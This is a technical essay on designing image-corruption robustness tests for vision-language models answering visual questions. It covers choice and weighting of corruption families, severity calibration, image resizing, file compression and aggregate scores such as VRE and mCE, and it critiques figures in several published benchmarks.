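These results come from image classification, and the numbers can't be carried over to VQA. The classifiers date from 2021 or earlier, and none of the five target sets consists of blurred, foggy or badly lit photographs. The best new design had a higher average correlation than ImageNet-C and its companion ImageNet-P, but both did better than it on ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection gathered in the same way as the original ImageNet. Laugros and colleagues couldn't explain this exception.

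A selection of 18 types chosen to have as little overlap as possible within each cluster averaged 0.748, the same as random selections of that design. Spreading the types over the clusters seems to matter more than fine-tuning the choice within them.

### How family weights change a ranking

Balance between families of corruption matters for VQA because an average over all types weights each family by its number of types. In VLM-RobustBench, colour and tone make up 10 of the 49 types, or 20% of the score, while JPEG compression makes up 2%, even though phones compress photographs more often than they shift hues.

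For example, Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answer 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean images. Saxena and colleagues compare them by mean corruption error, which expresses a model's errors as a percentage of a reference model's, so lower is better. The figures below are recalculated from their results for each category, except for the overall scores in the first row.

| What counts towards the score | Qwen3-VL-4B | Molmo2-8B |
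|---|---|---|
| All 49 types equally | 77.5 | 78.2 |
| All ten categories equally | 77.0 | 78.0 |
| All types except "upsample" | 77.5 | 77.8 |
| Weather, overlays and on/off operations, equally | 79.2 | 77.2 |

Qwen3-VL-4B leads overall, but Molmo2-8B leads on weather, overlays and on/off operations. Molmo2-8B also leads overall, 79.9 to 77.8, if these three categories are weighted by their number of types. A team building an app to read street signs in the rain might therefore choose Molmo2-8B despite its lower overall score.

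Almost half of Qwen3-VL-4B's lead comes from one of the 49 operations, "upsample", an enlargement that may have cropped the pictures. The lead is also tiny, at 0.7% of the reference model's errors, or about one question in 869 for a typical condition. It would be safer to call the two models equal overall and report that their strengths differ by corruption family.

Padding also affects the average drop. If ten harmful types each lower a model's score by 8 points, adding ten harmless ones cuts the average drop to 4, although the model has not improved. A tester should therefore fix the weights before seeing any results and publish the score for each family, so readers can apply their own weights. For a set that supports a particular product, the weights should match how often its users encounter each kind of damage. If those frequencies are unknown, equal weight for each family is easier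 to defend than equal weight for each type.

### The harmful family depends on the question

Usama and colleagues tested LLaVA 1.5, an older VLM, on two datasets with all 19 of their types. TextVQA asks about writing in the picture, such as the year on a calendar. GQA asks about objects and their relations, or about the scene, such as whether it is overcast. Clean accuracy was 57.5% on TextVQA and 62.5% on GQA. Subtracting the accuracy at the highest severity gives these approximate drops, in percentage points:

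| Corruption | TextVQA | GQA |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 12.5 | 11 |
| Pixelation | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Elastic transform | 6 | 13 |
| Contrast | 6 | 10 |
| Impulse noise | 4.5 | 12.5 |

On TextVQA, zoom blur does about twice as much harm as an elastic transform. On GQA, the elastic transform does slightly more harm than zoom blur, and impulse noise, the mildest of the five corruptions on TextVQA, is one of the worst. A set designed around object questions might leave out zoom blur as a rare camera effect and so miss one of the most harmful corruptions for a model that reads signs.

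Usama and colleagues write that contrast changes hardly affect GQA and do more harm to TextVQA, but their figures show a larger drop on GQA. For TextVQA, they first describe glass blur as the mildest blur, with 56% accuracy at the highest level, and later list it among the most damaging corruptions, so the glass blur results are unusable until someone reruns the experiment.

Their explanation is that models like LLaVA rely on coarse structure and make less use of fine detail. This fits the small drops under JPEG compression, which mainly discards fine detail. But blur also discards fine detail and does far more harm on TextVQA, so the amount and kind of detail lost must also matter.

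VLM-RobustBench reports a similar contrast between datasets. For all three InternVL3.5 models, the worst condition is the strongest "upsample" corruption on MMBench and the strongest zoom blur on MMMU-Pro. Within MMBench, the categories with the largest average drops are image style (5.3 points), attribute comparison (5.3) and understanding structured images with text (4.8). The drop in image style may be partly a labelling problem, because a corruption such as posterisation, which reduces the number of colours, can make a photograph look like a print.

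Documents need a further distinction between ordinary text and charts, tables or diagrams. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) introduces OCR-Robust, which tests how well models read and reason about text in damaged images. It has 482 samples with scene text or ordinary documents and 330 with charts, tables or geometry diagrams. Every model had a lower worst-case robustness score on the second group. The paper suggests that charts, tables and diagrams depend on fine visual cues. This seems plausible, because the rest of a sentence can help a model guess a blurred word, but the rest of a bar chart gives little help with the height of a blurred bar. A set that includes only printed pages would probably overstate a model's robustness on charts.

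The way people photograph documents also suggests corruptions that general lists leave out. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) covers 7,093 samples, takes account of lighting, screen displays, image quality and capture method, and finds that models with similar overall accuracy often fail under different document factors. In a test set for photographed documents, the striped pattern that appears when someone photographs a screen is probably more important to include than snow.

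### One corruption or several at once

VLM-RobustBench and the image sets by Ishmam and colleagues and by Usama and colleagues apply one corruption at a time, which makes the cause of a drop in performance clear. But Laugros and colleagues note that natural shifts usually change many attributes of a picture together. For example, a phone photograph taken at night may be dark, noisy, blurred by a shaking hand and compressed by a messaging app.

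The accuracy drops from individual corruptions don't necessarily add up to the drop from their combination. Suppose noise alone lowers accuracy by 3 points, blur alone by 4, and the two together by 12. The extra 5 points come from the interaction, perhaps because the model could read blurred letters or noisy letters but not letters with both defects. The combined drop can also be smaller than the sum if the same questions fail under both corruptions.

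Testing every combination is impractical. The 49 types in VLM-RobustBench form 1,176 pairs, and running each pair at a single strength on 869 questions would take more than a million answers per model. A few fixed chains that imitate real situations are more useful, such as darkness, motion blur, noise and JPEG compression for the night photograph. The steps should follow the order in a camera, where blur arises before the light reaches the sensor, the sensor adds noise, and compression comes last. If the noise were added first, the blur would smooth much of it away. The set should also keep the single corruptions and score them separately, because a drop in score under a four-step chain doesn't show which step caused it.

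Some sets already combine corruptions without labelling them as combinations. In VLM-RobustBench, "colour jitter" changes brightness, contrast and saturation together, and the "affine" operation rotates and rescales. Saving images in a compressed format can add another corruption, as in ImageNet-C, where the noisy images are stored as JPEG files. Mintun and colleagues avoided this by corrupting the images in memory, and they warn that loading a compressed file instead can change the results, especially for corruptions made of fine detail.

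### Corruptions that resemble the training data

A broad list of corruptions doesn't help much if the models have trained on them, so researchers usually remove the operations in ImageNet-C from the training data before testing. Mintun and colleagues showed that this isn't enough, because a different operation can produce similar images.

In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers on distorted copies of their training images (data augmentation) and tested them under motion blur. None of the training operations was a blur, but classifiers trained with geometric operations still did much better than the ordinary classifier, apparently because overlaying shifted copies of a picture looks like a blur. Colour operations brought no gain. Training on even a few examples of a corruption can be enough to protect against it. When the researchers mixed images with impulse noise into the training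 data, the error under impulse noise stayed low until the noisy share was almost zero.

They then built a test set of unfamiliar corruptions. They measured how each of 30 new operations changed a trained classifier's internal features, and kept the ten whose effects were least like those of ImageNet-C. One scatters sparkles over the picture, and another covers it with a checkerboard. They set the strengths so that an ordinary classifier made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C, and settled on the selection method before looking at the results for any augmentation.

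| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on the new set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 58.1% | 57.7% |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% |

AugMix, which blends several simple distortions, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, score equally well on ImageNet-C. On the new set, AugMix keeps more than half of its advantage over ordinary training, but Patch Gaussian keeps only about an eighth. Some of the methods did generalise, but you couldn't tell which from ImageNet-C scores. Results on the new set also depend on which corruptions it contains. If two of its ten were removed, Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would do almost no better than ordinary training.

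The problem is harder to check for VLMs, because developers often don't disclose their training images. Images from the web are usually JPEG-compressed, which may be why even compression at quality 20 lowers the MMBench scores of the Qwen3-VL models by only 0.3 points on average. This result is reassuring for people who send compressed photographs to these models, but it is weak evidence that the models would also withstand damage that is rare in their training images.

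Besides flips, Saxena and colleagues recommend training on blur, elastic deformations and heavy resampling. If developers follow this advice, scores on those parts of VLM-RobustBench will no longer measure how models handle unfamiliar damage. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other data, with one group for development and a dissimilar group for the final test. The maintainers of a VQA set could publish most of their corruptions and keep a few unusual ones private, at strengths that make a reference model lose about as many correct answers as the published ones do.

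Training on expected damage still makes sense for a particular product. A developer whose camera sits behind a wet windscreen should train on rain, then test on rain in photographs the model hasn't seen. A good score there supports a claim about wet windscreens, but any claim about damage in general should be tested on the private corruptions.

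## How should the severity levels be set?

Each severity level stands for a setting that the tester chose in the corruption software. The table shows part of the schedule that Saxena and colleagues use in VLM-RobustBench.

| Corruption | Setting | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation (black is 0, white is 1) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Darkening | Share of the brightness kept | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
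| Gaussian blur | Radius in pixels | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| JPEG compression | Quality setting | 80 | 50 | 20 |
| Rotation | Degrees | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Text overlay | Font size in pixels | 24 | 48 | 72 |

The labels only show the order of severity within each row. Saxena and colleagues arranged the values so that the damage looks worse from left to right, but they report no measurement showing that high noise is as strong as high rotation. The labels also can't be compared between sets. Ishmam and colleagues took their five levels from ImageNet-C and from imgaug, a software library for altering images. The organisers of the M-VQA Challenge number their five levels 4 to 8, so level 4 is the mildest in their set but the second strongest in ImageNet-C. They list no settings for these levels on the competition's website.

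To make severity levels comparable, the tester has to base them on something other than the software's own settings. The table lists the main options, starting with those settings alone.

| Anchor | How the tester sets a level | What two images at the same level share |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter steps | Chooses the settings by hand | The same setting of the same operation |
| Image-quality measure | Adjusts the setting until a formula gives a target value | The same measured change |
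| Human performance | Adjusts it until people rate or answer at a target level | The same difficulty for people |
| Equal model loss | Adjusts it until a reference model loses a target number of answers | The same difficulty for that model |
| Physical units | Simulates a stated condition, such as fog with 100 metres of visibility | The same situation in the world |

### Parameter steps

Choosing settings by hand takes little effort, and anyone can reproduce a level by copying the numbers. But equal steps in a setting rarely cause equal drops in score. On MMBench, the three Qwen3-VL models lose an average of 0.2 points at low pixelation, 0.4 at mid and 6.1 at high. Nearly all of the drop occurs between mid and high, and three levels are too few to show where it begins.

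The same setting can also affect two images in opposite ways. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, point out that brightening makes objects easier to see in a dark image and harder to see in a bright one. The strongest brightening in VLM-RobustBench multiplies pixel values by 2.5. On a scale from 0 to 1, this raises a dark area at 0.2 to a mid-range 0.5, but turns everything above 0.4 white.

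*Degraded Reference Image Quality Assessment* (2021) deals with this by adapting the corruption strength to the content of each image, so that each level represents a certain perceived quality. The setting for a level then varies between images, so the tester must publish it for every file.

### Image-quality measures

The simplest quality measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the two versions of an image pixel by pixel. With pixel values between 0 and 1,

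$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}} = -20\log_{10}(\mathrm{RMSE})$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels and RMSE is its square root. The unit is the decibel (dB), and a higher value means a closer match to the original.

For Gaussian noise, the RMSE is simply the standard deviation, apart from a small correction for pixels that hit black or white. Darkening to a fraction $f$ changes a pixel of value $x$ by $(1-f)x$. If the root-mean-square pixel value of the image is 0.5, the RMSE is therefore $0.5(1-f)$. The settings in VLM-RobustBench then work out as follows:

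| Corruption | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 34 dB | 24 dB | 20 dB |
| Darkening | 16 dB | 9 dB | 7 dB |

By PSNR, even the mildest darkening is worse than the strongest noise. A tester who used PSNR to match the two would pair noise of 0.10 with a brightness loss of only a fifth. Yet VLMs lose few correct answers even when images are darkened to a tenth of their brightness, as their low rates of harmful flips show. PSNR falls with any change in pixel values, and darkening changes nearly every pixel while leaving most shapes intact. Shifting the picture slightly sideways would also give a poor PSNR, although it would make almost no question harder.

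Other measures come closer to human vision. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and visual information fidelity (VIF) estimates how much of the visual information survives. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity* (2021) notes that many versions of SSIM exist and that implementing it involves design choices, so a target SSIM value means little unless the tester also names the exact implementation.

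Perceived quality also depends on how large the picture appears to the viewer. *MB-SSIM* (2026) uses a database in which 17 people rated the same images from 50 and from 100 centimetres away. In one example, the ratings of five distorted versions of a picture were nearly equal at 50 centimetres but differed by up to 2.11 points at 100. A measure that gives each image a single score can't match both sets of ratings.

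Quality measures are still useful for checking a finished set. *Image Quality Assessment for Machines* (2025) computed PSNR and SSIM for each type of distortion in its database and found comparatively high, tightly grouped values for JPEG compression and pixelation. A tester who finds such a gap between types knows that an average over them will combine mild compression with much stronger distortions.

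### Human performance

The levels can be based on how good the images look to people. *DistortBench* (2026) borrows 25 distortion types from KADID-10k, an image-quality database whose makers chose five levels to be evenly spaced in perceived quality. The average rating falls by about half a point per level, from 4.08 at level 1 to 3.52, 3.06, 2.50 and 2.01. In *Cuid* (2020), experts adjusted contrast changes, JPEG compression and motion blur by eye until each had levels matching three descriptions, which ranged from perceptible but not annoying to very annoying.

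For a question-answering test, it makes more sense to measure whether people can still do the task than how annoying they find the image. A photograph with a green cast can be ugly but perfectly readable, while a slightly blurry picture of a price tag may look fine even though the price is illegible.

Hu and colleagues did this for recognising cars. About 2,000 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers measured the strength of each corruption as visual change, which is 1 minus VIF (or 0 if the change is invisible or improves the picture). They then looked for the level of visual change at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the original images.

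| Corruption | Tolerated change, ImageNet photographs | Tolerated change, CIFAR-10 (very small images) |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |

These thresholds show that equal VIF doesn't mean equal difficulty, even for people. At a visual change of 0.6, colour jitter impairs recognition but defocus blur doesn't. The thresholds differ between image collections, so a tester can't copy them for a new dataset. They also depend on statistical significance. With more participants, smaller losses become significant and the tolerated range shrinks, even though human vision hasn't changed. A fixed rule, such as a loss of at most 5 points, avoids this problem.

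In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) drop fixed levels altogether. They draw the strength of each corruption at random, measure the visual change in every resulting image, and fit a smooth curve of accuracy against visual change. The score is the area under that curve:

$$\hat{R}_a = \int_0^1 s_a(v)\,dv$$

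Here $v$ is the visual change and $s_a(v)$ is the fitted accuracy at that change. Every part of the range gets equal weight, even if most test images fall in one part.

Five fixed levels can leave large gaps in the range of visual change. Shen and colleagues divided that range into 40 equal bins and counted how many held at least 20 ImageNet-C images. For the nine corruptions they checked, ImageNet-C covered between 33% of the range (motion blur and glass blur) and 59% (brightness). For Gaussian noise, it had almost no images in the lower half of the range. These gaps affected the ranking of two related classifiers. One was more accurate on ImageNet-C, but the other scored higher over the whole range. Random settings can also leave gaps. They covered only 59% of the range for shot noise, because the noise grows exponentially with the setting and few draws land on mild values.

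The study collected answers from 7,718 people on 14 corruptions. At the same level of visual change, people did about equally well under all four types of noise, and about equally well under five types of blur. VIF therefore seems to be a fair common scale for people within these two families, and a tester could collect human answers for one type of noise and reuse them for another. At the strongest settings, however, the most robust networks did better under uniform noise than under Gaussian noise.

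For VQA, the main limitation of both studies is their task. Participants had to recognise objects at a glance, but a blur that leaves a car recognisable can make its number plate unreadable. VIF also doesn't apply to rotations, flips or other geometric changes. A VQA tester needs people's answers to the actual questions, which a human check of label preservation already provides. The highest level could then be the strongest setting at which, say, 90% of the people who can answer from the clean image can still answer from the damaged one. This method also works for geometric corruptions and keeps most of the recorded answers valid.

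### Equal model loss

Another option is to adjust every corruption until a reference model loses the same number of answers. Suppose the target is a 5-point drop on MMBench, averaged over the three Qwen3-VL models. The results of Saxena and colleagues show which of their levels comes closest:

| Corruption | Closest level | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Upsample (enlargement) | Low | 2.3 points |
| Zoom blur | Mid | 4.7 points |
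| Solarisation | Mid | 5.0 points |
| Elastic transform | Mid | 6.0 points |
| Shot noise | High | 5.1 points |
| Pixelation | High | 6.1 points |
| JPEG compression | High | 0.3 points |

For these models, zoom blur at medium severity is about as hard as shot noise at high severity. JPEG compression would have to go far below quality 20 to reach the target, and by then people might not be able to answer the questions.

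If the tester sets severity levels so that each corruption causes Qwen3-VL the same loss, the results can't show which corruptions are hard. Qwen3-VL would appear equally vulnerable to blur and noise only because the tester chose levels that made it so. The results can still show differences between models. If another model loses 5 points under the adjusted shot noise and 9 under the adjusted zoom blur, it is weaker on zoom blur, relative to shot noise, than Qwen3-VL is.

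Mintun and colleagues used this anchor well when they matched their unfamiliar corruptions to ImageNet-C. They wanted to compare training methods on two lists of corruptions, so the lists needed to be equally difficult for a reference classifier.

The reference model should be excluded from the comparison because its own drops are uninformative. Averaging over several reference models is safer than using one, because a single model's peculiarities would affect every level.

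### Physical units

A level can also describe a physical condition, such as shutter speed, amount of light or visibility. For example, a camera with a 60-degree view and images 1,600 pixels wide has about 27 pixels per degree. If the user's hand turns at 10 degrees per second during a 1/20-second exposure, the smear covers half a degree, or about 13 pixels. This is close to the high level of motion blur in VLM-RobustBench, which is 15 pixels long. With a 1/200-second exposure, the smear would be 1.3 pixels.

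Physical levels are the easiest to relate to a product, because an engineer can find out how often users take photographs with an exposure of a twentieth of a second. But simulating fog at a physical level requires the distance to everything in the picture, which an ordinary photograph doesn't record, because fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Visibility is usually defined as the distance at which only 5% of an object's contrast is left, so if visibility is 100 metres, an object 20 metres away keeps 55% of its contrast. The fog setting in VLM-RobustBench is an opacity between 0.2 and 1.0, which corresponds to no particular visibility.

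Physical units also don't help compare different corruptions, since no amount of rain is equal to a given shutter speed. They suit a test for one product, where each level only has to match the real condition it represents.

For a general VQA set, human answers are the best basis for setting the highest severity level, because they also help keep the labels valid. The tester can set the lower levels by hand and publish the settings with the measured PSNR or VIF of the files. Equal model loss is better used for matching one list of corruptions to another.

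### Does severity predict difficulty?

Saxena and colleagues conclude that severity is a weak predictor of difficulty for VLMs. Part of their evidence compares different corruptions. They report that low-severity glass blur lowered the average MMBench score of nine models by 8.1 points, while high-severity darkening lowered it by only 1.6. They call this the "severity paradox".

The result is paradoxical only if "low" and "high" mean the same for both corruptions, and nobody has matched the two scales. With other settings, the order could easily reverse. The comparison does show that a picture can look much worse to a person and still be easier for a model, so levels set by eye may not reflect difficulty for the model. It doesn't show that stronger damage is no harder than weaker damage.

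The average drop of 1.6 points for darkening across all nine models is also doubtful. Elsewhere in the paper, the three Qwen3-VL models lose an average of 3.99 points under the same condition, so the other six would have to lose an average of only about 0.4 points. That seems unlikely, because high darkening turned more of the other six models' answers from right to wrong than it did for two of the three Qwen models.

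The 3.99 can't be right either if the counts of changed answers are correct. Darkening turned 2.7%, 4.0% and 2.5% of the Qwen models' answers from right to wrong, an average of 3.1%. Accuracy can't drop by more than the share of answers that go from right to wrong, so at least one of the published figures is wrong. The broader contrast probably still holds, since low glass blur turned more answers from right to wrong than high darkening did in all nine models.

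The other evidence compares severity levels within a single corruption, where their order is meaningful. For each of nine models and 42 corruptions, Saxena and colleagues checked whether the three drops grew with severity, which gave 378 series.

| Dataset | Series that break the order | Average rank correlation between severity and drop |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench | 30.2% (114 series) | 0.71 |
| MMMU-Pro | 56.1% (212 series) | 0.34 |

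The rank correlation is 1 if the drop grows at every step, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed.

The paper defines a violation in two ways. In the main text, a series breaks the order only if the drop gets smaller at some step, so ties don't count. By the definition in the results table's caption, a series breaks the order whenever the drop doesn't strictly increase, which would include ties. On 869 questions, the drop moves in steps of about 0.12 points, so ties must be common under mild corruptions. The violation rates could therefore be noticeably lower under the first definition, and it isn't clear which one the paper used to calculate them.

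Harmless corruptions inflate the violation rate under either definition. If a corruption has no real effect, its three drops are small accidental differences, which are in increasing order only one time in six. The series therefore breaks the order 83% of the time, and its average correlation is 0. Many corruptions in VLM-RobustBench are nearly harmless on MMMU-Pro, where half of the high-severity drops are at most 1 point.

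If some of the series were in random order and the rest rose perfectly, 67% would have to be random to produce the 56.1% violation rate on MMMU-Pro. The average correlation would then be 0.33, close to the published 0.34. For MMBench, the random share would be 36% and the correlation 0.64, a little below the published 0.71. This doesn't prove the assumption, but both results are roughly what one would see if raising the severity reliably increased the damage from harmful corruptions and made no difference for the rest.

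Saxena and colleagues reject chance as an explanation because their corruptions are deterministic. Fixed random seeds guarantee that a second run gives the same result, but the questions are still a sample, and another sample could put the levels in a different order.

On average, however, harm rises with severity. On MMBench, the share of answers that change from right to wrong rises from 1.8% at low severity to 3.4% at mid and 6.3% at high. The number of results with a drop of more than 10 points rises from 2 to 9 to 38, out of 378 at each level. Severity therefore predicts average harm fairly well within this set, but it doesn't reliably predict which of two different corruptions will do more harm.

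Even human ratings don't always fall as severity increases. In the KADID-10k ratings behind *DistortBench*, the average rating rose at some step for 3 of the 25 types. A more useful monotonicity check for VLMs would ignore corruptions that do no measurable harm, and would count a violation only if the performance drop shrinks from one severity level to the next by more than a margin fixed in advance, such as 1 point. Some violations would remain, and the tester should look at the image files before drawing conclusions about the model.

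### Glass blur

Glass blur is the clearest case of a drop that shrinks as severity rises. The figures are average drops on MMBench, in points:

| Model family | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Gemma 3 (one model) | 10.7 | 8.2 | 5.5 |

The differences are too large and regular to be accidental. Molmo2 follows the pattern only weakly, with an average drop of 6.9 points at low severity and 6.1 at high severity.

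The cause could be the models or the software. In ImageNet-C, glass blur applies a Gaussian blur, swaps pixels with random neighbours, and then blurs the image again. Its settings are the width of the blur, how far pixels may move, and how many rounds of swapping to run. Saxena and colleagues publish only the width, which is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.3 pixels at the three levels.

If the other two settings stay the same at every level, a higher level would smooth the image more without adding any swapping. The first blur makes neighbouring pixels more alike, so swapping them changes less, and the last blur averages out much of the scrambling that remains. A Gaussian blur 0.5 pixels wide leaves 64% of the strength of independent pixel noise, while widths of 0.9 and 1.3 leave 31% and 22%. Swapped pixels aren't exactly independent noise, but the effect should be similar. "Low" would then be the most scrambled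 of the three images, and the models would be reacting to the scrambling as one would expect.

This explanation fits two other results. Mintun and colleagues found that glass blur affects classifiers more like noise than like blur. On MMBench, ordinary Gaussian blur is not among the five most harmful corruptions for any model, even at its highest setting, so smoothing alone seems to do these models limited harm.

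If the swapping distance also grows with the level, as it does over most of the range in ImageNet-C, then the models do better on images that are both more scrambled and more blurred, which would be a real peculiarity of their vision. The evaluation code would show whether the distance grows. Without the code, a tester can vary one setting at a time, for example by trying three blur widths at each of three swapping distances. If accuracy rises with the width and falls with the distance, the published levels have mixed two opposite effects.

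Until then, the 8-point average drop is good evidence that this particular operation harms VLMs, but not that mild glass blur is worse than strong glass blur. The drop is also a problem for any summary that treats the low level as the gentlest test, because at low severity, glass blur is the most harmful corruption on MMBench for eight of the nine models.

### Image size

Several settings in VLM-RobustBench are in pixels, so their effect depends on the size of the image. A 2.5-pixel blur is 0.6% of the width of an image 400 pixels wide, but less than 0.2% of the width of one 1,600 pixels wide. Text in a 72-pixel font may cover the subject of the smaller image but only a corner of the larger one. Other settings, such as the share of the image that a patch covers, scale with the image.

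Resizing inside the model changes the severity again. Many VLMs resize an image before encoding it, some to a fixed size. The table shows what reaches an encoder that takes images 448 pixels wide, if the resizing averages neighbouring pixels.

| Original width | Blur of 2.5 pixels becomes | Noise of 0.10 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 448 pixels | 2.5 pixels | 0.10 (20 dB) |
| 900 pixels | 1.2 pixels | 0.05 (26 dB) |
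| 1,600 pixels | 0.7 pixels | 0.03 (31 dB) |

On the widest image, high blur and high noise are both about as strong as their low settings by the time the image reaches the encoder. An average over a dataset with varied image sizes therefore combines several severities, in proportions that differ between datasets. ImageNet-C largely avoids this because its images are all 224 pixels wide.

The same file can also have different severities for two models, because they resize it differently. With an encoder width of 896 pixels, as in Gemma 3, the blur on the 1,600-pixel image is 1.4 pixels wide after resizing, twice as much as at 448. Shrinking the input more reduces noise more, but it also loses small text in clean pictures. Testing models on the same files is fair for a buyer, because the resizing is part of the product. A researcher who wants to know which encoder tolerates noise better has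 to measure the corruption after resizing.

To make a corruption equally strong on images of different sizes, the tester can resize all images to a common width before corrupting them, or set the strength as a share of the width. A blur of 0.5% of the width is 8 pixels on the 1,600-pixel image and 2 pixels on a 400-pixel one, and becomes 2.2 pixels in both after resizing to 448. Setting the strength as a share of the width suits motion blur, since a given turn of the camera smears the picture across a fixed share of its view. Sensor noise arises in each pixel, so a fixed strength per pixel is more realistic for noise. With either method, the tester should publish the image sizes and, where possible, the size at which each model encodes them.

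### Saving the files

Saving a corrupted image as a JPEG, as in ImageNet-C, also changes its severity. On a noisy image, the compression removes some of the noise and adds block-shaped errors, so the tested condition differs from the scheduled one. *Degraded Reference Image Quality Assessment* treats noise followed by JPEG, blur followed by JPEG, and JPEG followed by JPEG as separate distortion combinations.

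Double compression makes the JPEG levels unreliable, because most photographs in existing datasets are already JPEG files. Saving an image at quality 80, the low level, removes little more detail if the image has already been strongly compressed, but it visibly degrades an uncompressed original.

The safest approach is to corrupt the images in memory, as Mintun and colleagues did, or to save them in a lossless format such as PNG. The usual objection is storage, since 869 images under 133 conditions make 115,577 files, or about 115 gigabytes at one megabyte each. If the tester has to use JPEG, the clean images should go through the same final compression at the same quality. Otherwise, the measured drop in performance includes the effect of JPEG compression.

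Compression probably lowers the accuracy of current VLMs only slightly, since even quality 20 does little harm and stored files normally have a much higher quality. But that result comes from compression alone and doesn't cover images that already contain noise, sparkles or other fine patterns. Compressing those images may make the corruption milder and the model look more robust than it is.

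## How do hundreds of conditions become one score?

A full run of VLM-RobustBench gives 133 accuracies under corruption for each model and dataset, but most readers want a single number. Papers condense them in several ways, and the choice of score can change which model ranks first.

### Mean drop and relative drop

Let $A_0$ be a model's clean accuracy, $A_c$ its accuracy under condition $c$, and $n$ the number of conditions. The mean drop is the average loss in percentage points, and the relative drop divides it by clean accuracy:

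$$\bar{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n}(A_0 - A_c), \qquad \text{relative drop} = \frac{\bar{\Delta}}{A_0}$$

A model that falls from 90% to 81% loses 9 points, and one that falls from 50% to 45% loses 5, but both have a relative drop of 10%.

The table compares the six models that Ishmam and colleagues tested. All of them are old, so the results are useful as a worked example but not as a guide to current systems. The last column is the paper's own composite score, Visual Robustness Error (VRE), where lower is better.

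| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under corruption | Mean drop | Relative drop | VRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 71.3% | 64.7% | 6.6 | 9.3% | 0.230 |
| LLaVA-7B | 78.3% | 70.5% | 7.8 | 10.0% | 0.258 |
| BLIP | 78.2% | 69.5% | 8.7 | 11.1% | 0.286 |
| LLaVA-13B | 79.8% | 71.1% | 8.7 | 10.9% | 0.290 |
| VLE | 77.1% | 67.7% | 9.4 | 12.2% | 0.316 |
| PNP | 64.8% | 40.5% | 24.3 | 37.5% | 0.712 |

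LLaVA-13B gets the most answers right under corruption, while ViLT has the best mean drop, relative drop and VRE. Both kinds of drop favour models with little accuracy to lose. The drops in the table are larger than the published ones because the published averages count the clean image as a sixth severity level. Leaving it out doesn't change the order of the models.

### A composite of five measures

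VRE combines five measures. In the table, $E_l$ is a model's error (1 minus accuracy) under one corruption at severity level $l$, and level 0 is the clean image.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| First-drop | $(E_1 - E_0)/E_0$ |
| Range of error | (largest error − smallest error) / smallest error |
| Error rate | Slope of the best-fitting line through the errors at successive levels |
| Average error | Mean of $E_l$ |
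| Average difference | Mean of $E_l - E_0$ over the five damaged levels |

These measures have different ranges, so Ishmam and colleagues rescale each one to run from 0 to 1 (min-max scaling) before taking a weighted average:

$$M = \frac{M' - \min M'}{\max M' - \min M'}, \qquad \mathrm{VRE} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i M_i$$

$M'$ is the raw value of a measure. The minimum and maximum are taken over every pair of model and corruption in the study. $M_i$ is the model's average on measure $i$ over all corruptions, and each weight $w_i$ is 0.2 by default.

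First-drop and range of error penalise accurate models because both measures divide by an error that is smaller for those models. If LLaVA-13B and ViLT both lose 5 points at level 1, the first-drop is 0.25 for LLaVA-13B, whose clean error is 20.2%, and 0.17 for ViLT, whose clean error is 28.7%. Average error is the only measure that rewards getting more answers right. Ishmam and colleagues report that LLaVA-13B wins when average error has a weight of 0.6 and the other measures have 0.1 each, but recalculating from their tables puts LLaVA-7B slightly ahead of it (0.217 to 0.223) and ViLT fifth of six.

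Min-max scaling also makes each model's score depend on which other models are in the study. PNP, the weakest of the six, sets the maximum for three of the five measures. Without it, ViLT's VRE would rise from 0.23 to about 0.28, even with the same answers. ViLT's lead over LLaVA-7B would shrink from 0.028 to about 0.01. That is no bigger than the difference between the two VRE scores the paper gives for ViLT in separate tables (0.230 and 0.221).

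PNP's results also look wrong. Its error jumps from 35.2% on clean images to 57.0% under the mildest brightness change, then rises only to 58.8% at the strongest level. The mildest brightness change raises no other model's error by more than 1 point. PNP's error rises by at least 21 points under the mildest level of every corruption. The clean and damaged runs may have used different settings, in which case one faulty baseline has shifted the VRE of all six models.

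The choice of other models can even reverse a ranking. In an invented study with two equally weighted measures, model A has an average error of 0.30 and a first-drop of 0.10, and model B has 0.25 and 0.20. Only the third model changes:

| Third model's average error and first-drop | Composite for A | Composite for B | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.50 | A |
| 0.30 and 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | B |

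A tester who wants a composite score should fix the endpoints of each scale in advance, so that adding a model doesn't change the existing scores.

### Mean corruption error

Mean corruption error (mCE) comes from ImageNet-C. For each corruption type $t$, the tester adds up the errors over the severity levels $s$ and divides by the total for a reference model. The score is the average over all $T$ types:

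$$\mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_s E_{t,s}^{\text{model}}}{\sum_s E_{t,s}^{\text{ref}}}$$

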